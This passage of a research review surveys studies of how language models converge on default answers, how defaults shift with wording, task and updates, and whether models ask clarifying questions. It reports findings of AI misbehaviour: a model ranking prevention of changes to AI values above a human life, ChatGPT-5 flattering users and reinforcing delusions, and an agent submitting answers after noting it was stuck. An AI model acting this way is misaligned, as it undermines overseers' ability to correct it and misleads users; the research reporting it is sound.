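where D is the average distance between two answers: from random pairs, from different models on the same prompt, or from one model on the same prompt. N is 1 if rival models differ no more than a model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. For embeddings, the distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N = 0.719/0.794, or about 0.91. For the use of headings N was only 0.24, and for the way answers open it was 0.12. Prompts rarely specify headings or opening lines, so these are defaults too, and models clearly differ on them.

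The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 vendors, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average embedding distance between vendors fell slightly on the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind*, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. It fell further on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, from about 0.50 to below 0.40. Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distances fell between 2024 and 2026, among 15 models. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance between models rose by 9.6%. Newer models may agree more on the gist of an answer but differ more in its details.

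### Oaks, hammers and lighthouses

The strongest evidence for the view comes from counting exact matches between one-word answers, which doesn't require embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and most models answered each one eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. When the prompt was to pick a word, 46% of answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Agreement was much weaker in some others, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up 23%.

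Even models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. Ketchup was the usual condiment, and 91% of the other answers were mustard.

The models' answers seem to be more alike than people's. Parikh compared 20 of the categories with older surveys of American students, using the first example each student gave. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students'. For trees, 31% of students said oak. The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could and the models gave only one, but the gap is large, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) gave several standard creativity tests to models and people, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that the models' answers were substantially more alike than the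 people's.

The census is a clean measurement of something fairly trivial, since it rarely matters to a user whether a model says oak or maple. Stories are closer to what people request. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts were variants of "Write a story". Of the stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse". About half featured a lighthouse. The name Elias was 900 times as frequent as in a large collection of recent novels.

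### A controversial opinion that most models share

Opinions can converge as well. In *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026), ModelCompare asked 12 models from ten labs for their most controversial opinion of humans, three times each. One model refused once. Of the 35 answers, ModelCompare counted 29 as making the same point, that people put belonging ahead of truth. GPT-6.1 Sol answered, "Humans are more loyal to belonging than to truth," and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered, "Humans do not have principles; they have loyalties."

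This was a commercial site's informal test with one prompt, so it illustrates the view well but is weak evidence for it. ModelCompare also grouped the answers generously. It counted GPT-6 Astra's complaint that people make convenience look like principle, even though that complaint doesn't mention belonging. Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026) reports that a later run with 14 models gave a similar result, 35 of 41. The prompt told the models not to hedge, and Tech Times UK notes that the site didn't try a neutral wording.

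### Do generic prompts simply invite stock answers?

A sceptic could reply that rival models would give more varied answers if users asked for something more specific, and this is partly true. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of the metaphor prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. However, more answers became impossible to classify, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

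Rewording a prompt often shifts all the models toward the same new answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found a similar shift within individual models in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. When they banned overused names from stories, the models began to overuse other names. In *IDEAFix* (2026), specific briefs made individual ideas more novel, but models from different vendors still proposed similar solutions, mostly digital ones.

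So the reply explains some of the similarity, but probably not most of it. The students' answers are also evidence against it, because "name a tree" is just as generic a prompt for a person.

### The same favourite at different rates

A more serious objection is that two models can share a favourite answer and still behave quite differently. Suppose that models C and D each choose the main course for the Saturday dinner, with these invented probabilities:

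| Main course | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable and bean chilli | 90% | 40% |
| Pasta bake | 5% | 35% |
| Seafood paella | 5% | 25% |

Both models favour chilli, so comparing only their favourites would show perfect agreement. But a user who asks three times has a 27% chance of seeing anything other than chilli from C (1 − 0.9³) and a 94% chance from D (1 − 0.4³).

The chance that two requests get the same dish comes from multiplying the two probabilities for each dish and adding up the results. If one person asks C and another asks D, it is

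0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.39

If both people ask C, the chance that they get the same dish is 0.815, and if both ask D, it is 0.345. A person who asks D is more likely to match someone who asks C than someone else who asks D, because D's answers vary a lot and C nearly always gives the dish that D gives most often. This doesn't mean the two models have the same defaults. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that answers from different models were sometimes more alike than answers from the same model.

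ModelCompare's results may show a difference of this kind, but three attempts per model are too few to be sure. All 12 models gave the shared opinion at least once. Seven gave it every time, while GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4 each gave it only once.

The census has more runs and shows clearer differences. Claude Fable 5 answered gouda and mango all eight times, while the usual answers were cheddar and apple. Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were by averaging −log₂ of each answer's estimated probability among all the other models' answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 1.99, which means its answers were typically about half as likely as Opus 4.5's to match the other models'.

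For 56 of the 93 models tested alongside others from their family, the model with the most similar rare answers was from the same family. The expected number would be about 43 if models differed only in how often they avoid common answers and how obscure their alternatives are. Vendors' models may therefore have their own defaults, even though nearly every model in the test answers "oak".

### Why models from different vendors might converge

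*Artificial Hivemind* does not establish what causes the similarity. The main possible causes are overlapping training text, similar preference training (which rewards the kinds of answers that people or other models preferred), and training on the output of rival models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* adds that most models have a similar design and learn by predicting the next fragment of text.

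The overlap in training text is well documented, at least for older models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) lists several families, including GPT, Llama and PaLM, whose developers used parts of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. To see whether the similarity begins with training on text, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested base models, which haven't been through post-training. Their metaphors varied when the prompt was plain, but clear favourites appeared when it began like a cheerful assistant's reply. Base models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families all compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge more often than to anything else. For time, Llama's most common metaphor was a river, while OLMo's and Qwen's was a thief.

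This suggests that many shared favourites exist before post-training and that an assistant-like setting brings them out. It doesn't show which text they come from. Word frequency alone can't explain them, since the top answer in Parikh's census was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text that doesn't overlap, which Fortier and colleagues didn't attempt.

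*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that preference training could push models towards the same answers because people who rate answers tend to favour conventional ones. Researchers have tested this on open models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. In the census, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the field's most common answer 23% of the time. The share rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, but only to 58% after preference training. Preference training may matter more for longer answers. Qiu and colleagues found that it cut the embedding distance between models from two open projects from 0.252 to 0.172. However, both projects come from the Allen Institute, so this is weak evidence about rival vendors.

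A small amount of post-training data can apparently have a large effect, at least when it matches what the model already tends to do. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's post-training data and found their 11 words in only 3,053 of 78,958 stories. Fortier and colleagues added single metaphors to the sample answers for a Llama base model. One extra example made an already common comparison more common, but the model needed five to seven copies of an example comparing time to a sandwich before it picked up the comparison.

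The evidence on training with rivals' output is thinner. Vu and colleagues took three copies of a small model, trained each on a different set of science or maths questions, and then retrained them for 15 rounds. When half of the training data was text that the three models had generated, their error rates on each set of questions became similar. This convergence in ability may not extend to favourite metaphors or story settings. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) notes that every model in this experiment contributed equally, whereas a few popular models probably produce most of the generated text online. Vendors now disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the likeness between GPT and Gemini, for example, comes from training on rivals' output.

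## The view that defaults depend on wording and model version

Comparing rival models' priorities, or their favourite trees, makes sense only if each model's defaults stay the same across wordings and model versions. If a default changes whenever the user adds a sentence or the vendor releases an update, a measurement of it applies only to the prompt and version tested, and calling it a "priority" overstates the result.

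Yang and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They studied prompts that a developer writes once and an app sends with every customer's message. One example, found online, tells the model to act as a trip adviser, ask about interests and dietary restrictions, sound friendly and casual, and avoid handling bookings. The prompt doesn't mention visas or the weather. If a customer asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, the model may or may not warn about entry rules and summer storms, and either answer complies with the prompt.

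### Sixty requirements for three tasks

Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Some requirements came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o generated the others by listing what could go wrong or by criticising the answers of smaller models. Three people per task then marked the requirements they considered important, and Yang and colleagues kept those that at least one person had marked.

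For each task, the researchers built 20 prompts by rotating through a list of 20 requirements. The first prompt states requirements 1 to 10, the second states 2 to 11, and so on, so each requirement appears in ten of the prompts. Each model answered 100 user messages under each prompt. A short program or a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked every answer against all 20 requirements, including the unstated ones. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

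The models in the first comparison were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. On average, they met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out, and in the worst case the rate fell by 93.1 points. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

Success depended heavily on the kind of requirement. Models reached the 98% mark on 70.7% of unstated format requirements, such as opening with a summary or avoiding special characters. They reached it on only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which, like the weather warning, apply only to some requests. Even that figure may be too high, because the judge model had instructions to count a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply.

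Developers don't seem to know which requirements they can leave out. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' own prompts even when the prompt omitted them.

Yang and colleagues found that the kind of requirement clearly affected average success rates, while the choice of model had no significant effect. This fits the view that rival models mostly make the same choices, but three models are too few to say much about vendors, and two models with the same average could succeed on different requirements.

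### The same gap under different prompts

Suppose neither of two prompts mentions visas, but a model warns about them in 80% of its answers to one and 60% of its answers to the other. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of variation for every requirement. For unstated requirements, the success rate had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated ones.

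Some of the variation in stated requirements came from conflicts between them. For example, telling a model to write for beginners made it less likely to describe error handling, even when the prompt asked for both. Without the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation for stated requirements was only 0.8 points, compared with 7.1 or 7.9 points for unstated ones (Yang and colleagues give both figures).

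This evidence shows stability across contexts, not across rewordings. The prompts differ in their other instructions, which could reasonably affect the visa warning. For example, a prompt that stresses safety for solo travellers gives the model a hint about visas, unlike a prompt about enthusiasm.

### What changes after an update

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of updates by comparing the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, and three generations of Llama's 70B model. Most success rates held steady or improved. However, for 5.9% of unstated requirements, the success rate fell by more than 20 points after an update, nearly double the share for stated ones.

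Falls this large are unlikely to be noise. Random variation is greatest when a model meets a requirement half the time. Even then, two independent sets of 100 answers from an unchanged model would show a fall of more than 20 points in only about two of every thousand comparisons.

The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable outputs when the prompt didn't ask for them. An app's product descriptions could therefore have become harder to scan after the switch, even if its prompt stayed the same.

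The default itself may not have changed, though. The product task also included requirements to avoid Markdown (the symbols that produce headings and bullet points) and special characters, and Yang and colleagues note that skimmability conflicts with other formatting requirements. If the August version followed those instructions better, its text would have become harder to skim as a side effect.

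A developer could easily miss such a change. To notice a violation, the developer has to read an answer where the requirement applies, the model has to violate it there, and the developer has to spot the problem. If these have probabilities r, v and s, the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of noticing at least one violation is

n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − r × v × s)

Suppose a visa warning matters for 20% of requests, the model omits it half the time, and the developer always spots the omission. Then r × v × s = 0.1 and n is about 29. Reading that many outputs is a lot of work for one requirement, and the developer would have to repeat it after every update.

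In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues report a much larger change in a single product. They tested how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user who drifts into conspiracy theories or delusions. These users rarely say whether they want the model to offer comfort, argue or suggest a doctor, so it has to choose. In August 2025, the version of ChatGPT-5 available to developers produced roughly ten times as much bad behaviour (such as flattery and reinforcing delusions) as good behaviour (such as pushing back). By October the ratio had reversed under the same model name. GPT-4o barely changed over the same period.

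The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts, and the August conversations came from an earlier project. OpenAI can also point that model name at a new version at any time, so the reversal may have been a deliberate correction. Even so, a researcher who published a profile of "ChatGPT-5" in August would have described behavior that users could no longer get in October.

Smaller changes occur between Claude releases. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes an informal trial in which one prompt asked for structured data but lacked some of the information. Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the data anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty structure.

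Anyone who measures such changes needs to know how much an unchanged model varies. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that most studies of drift lack this baseline, and proposes comparing two samples from the same model first. He also trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. So a default can look stable across versions at one reasoning setting but not at another.

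### Why stating everything also fails

Yang and colleagues found that developers can't reliably fix the fragility of unstated requirements by stating them all, because models miss more requirements when a prompt contains many. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements suffered far more than others. GPT-4o's success rate at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points, with no obvious conflict with other requirements to explain it.

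Yang and colleagues therefore built two optimizers, programs that improve a prompt automatically. One rewrites the prompt repeatedly and scores each version against all the requirements. The other searches for the combination of stated and unstated requirements that works best. On average, the optimizers raised success by 4.8%. The second also shortened prompts by 41% to 45%, partly by dropping instructions that the model followed anyway.

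This is useful, but the shorter prompt depends on the model's defaults, which an update can change. So Yang and colleagues recommend testing all the requirements after each update, including those the prompt doesn't state.

### Preferences that move with the question format

Wording affects how models answer survey questions about values, as well as how they write product descriptions. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned" and places the respondent on two axes, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Changing a few words in the question moved GPT-3.5 further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. For 23 of the 62 statements, the model agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

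GPT-3.5 and the other model in this experiment, Mistral 7B, shifted position on the chart as the wording changed, but both stayed in the libertarian left quarter under all ten wordings.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text, neither of which changes the meaning of a question. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the average answers of different countries. A researcher could therefore mistake a formatting effect for a cultural leaning.

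The models also compared job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Here the largest shifts came from asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale. As with the small Mistral models that gave neutral answers to moral dilemmas, the ranking appeared only because the model had to state a preference.

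### Tests on newer models

All of these models are now old. Yang and colleagues published their final paper in July 2026, but its main results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. They repeated the analysis on health advice and lesson planning, got similar results, and say these also hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025.

Much newer models still do worse when requirements are left unstated. *τ-Rec-Books* (2026) tests agents that recommend books, including one based on GPT-6.1 Sol. Agents succeeded on all four attempts in 95.5% of tasks when simulated users volunteered their requirements, but in only 9.9% when the requirements stayed hidden. These hidden tasks are harder than an ordinary underspecified prompt, because the agent has to work out the requirements from the books that the user rejects. In a third group of tasks, which is closer to everyday use, agents that failed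 to ask for every available fact still succeeded 52% of the time, since popular books often happen to suit people.

Sensitivity to the order of answer options seems to have become a smaller problem for many models. In *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings, models' scores with normal and reversed options correlated at 0.93 for multiple-choice questions and 0.73 for open-ended ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini, which shifted by up to 23.3 points. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which covers choices between sooner and later rewards, changing the surrounding context moved some of the 30 models by more than 20 points and hardly affected others. Sensitivity to these changes evidently varies by model, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for the others.

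The best recent evidence for the view comes from changing the task instead of the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make the same choices with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some of the choices were between two countries, such as which had "cooler people". For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the country preferences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least.

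In other questions, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or stopping an AI from being shut down. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 61% of outcomes significantly changed rank between at least two tasks, and the implied exchange rates varied even more. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for no region when given no task or when writing a news article or Reddit post.

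This is a problem for anyone who wants to publish a figure for the value a model places on a human life, but it is less clear that it shows the model's priorities are unstable. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would say, which is arguably what the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

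Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a more basic kind of consistency. They wrote seven versions of an outcome, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and the same alternative. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 passed this test in only 41.3% of cases. Reasoning raised the figure to 58.6%, and GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full model in both conditions. The test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, the results suggest that some of the "values" researchers infer from forced choices don't hold even when the choice changes slightly.

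### Evidence that some tendencies carry over

The most important counter-evidence is about risk. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models from six vendors a standard questionnaire designed for people, with items such as how likely the respondent would be to go whitewater rafting. The models also advised on 508 real dilemmas from 254 people. One man, for example, was considering a new career that might waste money and affect his wife. Such a request doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the model has to decide.

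Models that gave bolder answers to the questionnaire also gave riskier advice. Each additional point on the questionnaire's seven-point scale was associated with about five more risky recommendations per hundred. The link held under three versions of the prompts, and five models released after the main data collection roughly fitted the same line. Claude models tended to be among the boldest on the questionnaire and the riskiest in their advice. The link between answers and advice is hard to reconcile with the view that defaults depend only on wording, since the questionnaire and the dilemmas share almost no wording.

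But Fish and colleagues first excluded models that answered too inconsistently or couldn't do the tasks, which left only 29 of the 54. Their result therefore shows that tendencies carry over among fairly consistent models, but provides little evidence about the rest. The link between the questionnaire and the advice also disappeared at the lowest reasoning setting.

Models' choices between lotteries didn't predict their advice at all. Most Anthropic models were relatively cautious with large bets but bold on the questionnaire. The aversion to risk that Claude Opus 5 showed in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* may therefore not extend to its advice. A user who asks Claude about a career change may get bolder advice than its choices between bets would suggest, so "attitude to risk" is probably too broad a label for either tendency.

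A second study compares the effects of model and wording directly. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports. They measured the distance between sets of probabilities, with zero meaning identical. Changing details of the prompt, such as the traveller's background, produced distances of 0.13 to 0.33, while switching between sizes of Llama produced distances of 0.36 to 0.50. The model mattered more than the prompt, which counts against the fragility view. However, the Llama models come from the same vendor, so the result doesn't support vendor-wide priorities either.

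### Can averaging recover a priority?

Two models can differ consistently on average even if the difference reverses on some prompts. Suppose that model A adds an unrequested safety warning to 60% of its answers on average, and model B to 50%. Each model's rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 9 points, close to what Yang and colleagues found. If the two rates vary independently, the difference between them on a single prompt has a standard deviation of √(9² + 9²), or about 12.7 points. If the variation is also roughly bell-shaped, B will add warnings more often than A on about 22% of prompts.

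Averaging over 20 prompts divides the 12.7 by √20, which gives 2.8. B would now come out ahead only about once in 4,500 such comparisons, so a researcher with 20 prompts would almost always conclude that A is more cautious. The difference between the models is therefore real, but so is the instability, since a researcher with a single prompt would get it wrong about a fifth of the time.

Averaging, however, removes only variation that cancels out. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, all five models leaned more towards poorer countries when writing a video script and more towards richer ones when they had no task. Averaging over a thousand paraphrases of the question with no task would give a precise result for that setting, but it would be wrong for video scripts. To describe a model's priorities in general, a researcher has to vary the task as well as the wording, and report results for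 each task if they differ. The same applies to language, although in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) the ranking of moral concerns mostly stayed the same when the language changed, while the severity of judgements shifted.

Yang and colleagues' results don't rule out broad priorities either. They measured each requirement separately, but a priority would show up as several requirements rising and falling together. Their travel list includes visa rules, weather warnings and safety guidelines for solo travellers, which are all forms of caution. If an update made a model drop the weather warning but add the visa rules, its caution might not have changed, whereas a fall in all three would suggest a real change in what the model favours. The data are public, so someone could check this without running new tests.

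## Do models notice the gap and ask?

Users usually don't say in a prompt whether they would rather answer a question or correct a wrong guess. Whether a model asks or assumes is therefore also a default, and it may differ between vendors. Models may also differ in whether they notice that anything is missing in the first place.

Early tests such as AmbigQA (2020) used short questions with several valid answers, where, as *LHAW* points out, asking the user takes almost no effort. In 2024, Wildenburg and colleagues used their DUST dataset to test whether models leave an underspecified sentence open. For example, "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" doesn't settle who had the telescope. A model that leaves this open should assign about equal probability to the continuations "Andrei had a telescope" and "Danny had a telescope", and strongly prefer one only after a more specific sentence.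 But the models tested, from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, showed no significantly stronger preference after the specific sentences.

Mistral 7B did better when the prompt raised the issue. It identified the underspecified sentence in a pair 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also often misread sentences that weren't underspecified, so poor reading may explain part of the main result. Most of the models were base models rather than assistants.

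### Questions without their subject

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that rival assistants behave alike here. The researchers rewrote 142 factual questions without naming their subjects. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five models that anyone can download answered both the original and rewritten questions: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

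The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the shortened questions. The rate ranged from 31.7% for gpt-oss-120b to 35.9% for Qwen3-Next, a difference of only six questions out of 142 per model.

When the models answered the shortened questions anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. The models differed more in their error rates on shortened questions, from 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 60.0% for Gemma 3. Only 27 of the 471 attempts at shortened questions included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing.

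The rates may be similar partly because all five models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which could have discouraged them from asking. Two models with the same rate may also ask about different questions. The 33.7% depends almost entirely on a scoring correction. The raters first marked 238 of the 239 requests and refusals as right or wrong answers, and Sadi and colleagues relabelled them after a check. The correction seems justified, since "which chief do you mean?" isn't a wrong answer, but without it Sadi and colleagues would have reported that these models almost never ask.

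### When every sample agrees

One way to detect a gap is to have the model answer several times and see whether the answers differ. Some coding tools do this by generating several programs for a task, running them on the same inputs and grouping the programs that give the same outputs. If there are two or more groups, the tool asks the user a question; otherwise it returns a program without asking. Richter and Papadakis, in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, call the one-group case "semantic collapse".

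One of their examples is a task that asks for the largest value in a list of mixed types. Given the list 4, 9.5 and "pear", a program that looks for the largest number returns 9.5, and one that looks for the largest whole number returns 4. If six of ten programs returned 9.5 and four returned 4, the tool would ask which the user meant. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose the largest number, while the tests for this task required the largest whole number, so ten such programs would all agree and all be wrong. The choice of inputs also matters, because both kinds of program return 9 for the list 4, 9 and "pear".

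Richter and Papadakis found that all ten programs behaved identically for 50.3% to 73.0% of their underspecified exercises from a set called MBPP. Such agreement is harmless if the model picked the reading the user wanted, but in 23% to 55% of the exercises, the programs agreed on a wrong answer.

Ten samples can also agree by chance. A tool would need about 300 samples, too many for routine use, to have a 95% chance of catching a reading with a probability of 1%. A smaller increase helps only a little. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ambiguous exercises, going from 10 samples to 25 lowered the rate of collapse from 59.8% to 52.6%.

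Richter and Papadakis also simulated a tool that asks a question whenever the programs disagree. On the ambiguous exercises, the questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below its 75.8% on the original exercises. For 23.0% of the exercises, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything.

Agreement between samples shows only that a default is stable across runs. Suppose one user asks for the "largest value" and gets ten programs that return 9.5, while another asks for the "top item" and gets ten that return 4. The model's default is stable under each wording but changes between them, so sampling under either one alone reveals nothing to ask about. Near-identical runs can therefore coexist with the large differences between prompts that Yang and colleagues found. Sampling under several wordings would catch this gap, but it would still miss a wrong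 reading that the model defaults to under all of them.

### How often agents ask

Agents that work through long tasks have more reason to ask, because a wrong guess early on can spoil the work that follows. In *LHAW*, agents attempted tasks with details deleted and could ask a simulated user questions. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Using online tools | Office work | Code repair |
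|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

These differences are far larger than the six questions that separated the models in *Wrong with Confidence*. GPT-5.2 asked most often on all three kinds of task, and the Gemini models generally asked least. This looks like a difference between vendors, though OpenAI has only one model in the table. The task also matters a great deal, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 79% on office work to 11% on code repair.

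A test from two months later gave nearly the opposite result for OpenAI's models. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps into each of 300 database and coding tasks. Many of the gaps become apparent only as the agent works. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" may look complete until the agent finds that the database has no definition of "quick".

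On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7% of the gaps by asking questions and GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14.0%, compared with 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two GPT models also resolved the fewest gaps on the coding tasks.

Both results could be right. OpenAI may have made its newer models less likely to ask, or GPT models may readily ask about gaps in the request but rarely about gaps they find later. Either way, someone who concluded from the first test that OpenAI's models ask a lot would have predicted the second result badly.

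Trinh and colleagues argue that each model family has its own pattern of failure across tasks. The GPT models fit this fairly well, because both asked few questions on database and coding tasks, and more than half of their questions addressed a real gap. Claude Opus 4.6 fits less well, because 54.3% of its questions addressed a real gap on database tasks but only 26.3% did on coding tasks. In 45% of one class of its failures, it also wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

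### What the instructions and software change

How often a model asks also depends on what the prompt says about asking. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o cut much of the detail from 500 real software issues, then gave coding agents either the full or the shortened issue. They told the agent either that it could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral instruction) or that asking was critical to success (the strong instruction). Each cell shows how often the agent asked about shortened issues, then about full ones.

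| Model | Neutral instruction | Strong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The models almost never asked questions without an instruction about asking. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the ideal of asking about every shortened issue and no full one. Llama asked questions at about the same rate whether or not anything was missing, so its questions are weak evidence of whether it noticed a gap. DeepSeek-V2 almost stopped asking when the instruction encouraged it to ask more, which is hard to explain.

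These models are now old, so their exact rates are mainly of historical interest. But the three Claude models differed widely under the neutral instruction, which is some evidence against a vendor-wide default. More recently, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also found prompting unreliable. Its models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

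How often a model asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the software that runs it as an agent, decides what it sees and manages its use of tools. *AM-Bench* tested five models in four harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for clarification in 47.3% of underspecified runs in a harness called NullClaw but only 3.0% in one called OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% of runs in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw, so the choice of harness reversed which of the two models asked more often.

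Without NullClaw, though, the average rate of asking differed more between models than between harnesses. Within NullClaw, OpenAI's two models asked in about 10% of runs, while the two DeepSeek models and GLM-5.3 asked in 32% to 47%. There may therefore be a real difference between vendors that appears only in some harnesses.

### Whether the questions help

A model can notice a gap and still ask the wrong question. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems with one fact missing and a list of questions to choose from. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly for 98.0% of the school maths problems written as equations, but for only 49.9% of the logic problems and 42.3% of the planning problems. On logic, scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only problems that a model could solve with all the facts, so solving a problem and knowing what to ask are evidently separate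 skills. Newer models may well do better.

When agents do ask, the answers often help a lot. On the online-tool tasks in *LHAW*, being able to ask the user raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 42% to 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 39% to 71%. Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions for the same gain. On code repair, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points. Sonnet seldom asked and gained nothing, but it had started ten points ahead, so asking less isn't always a weakness.

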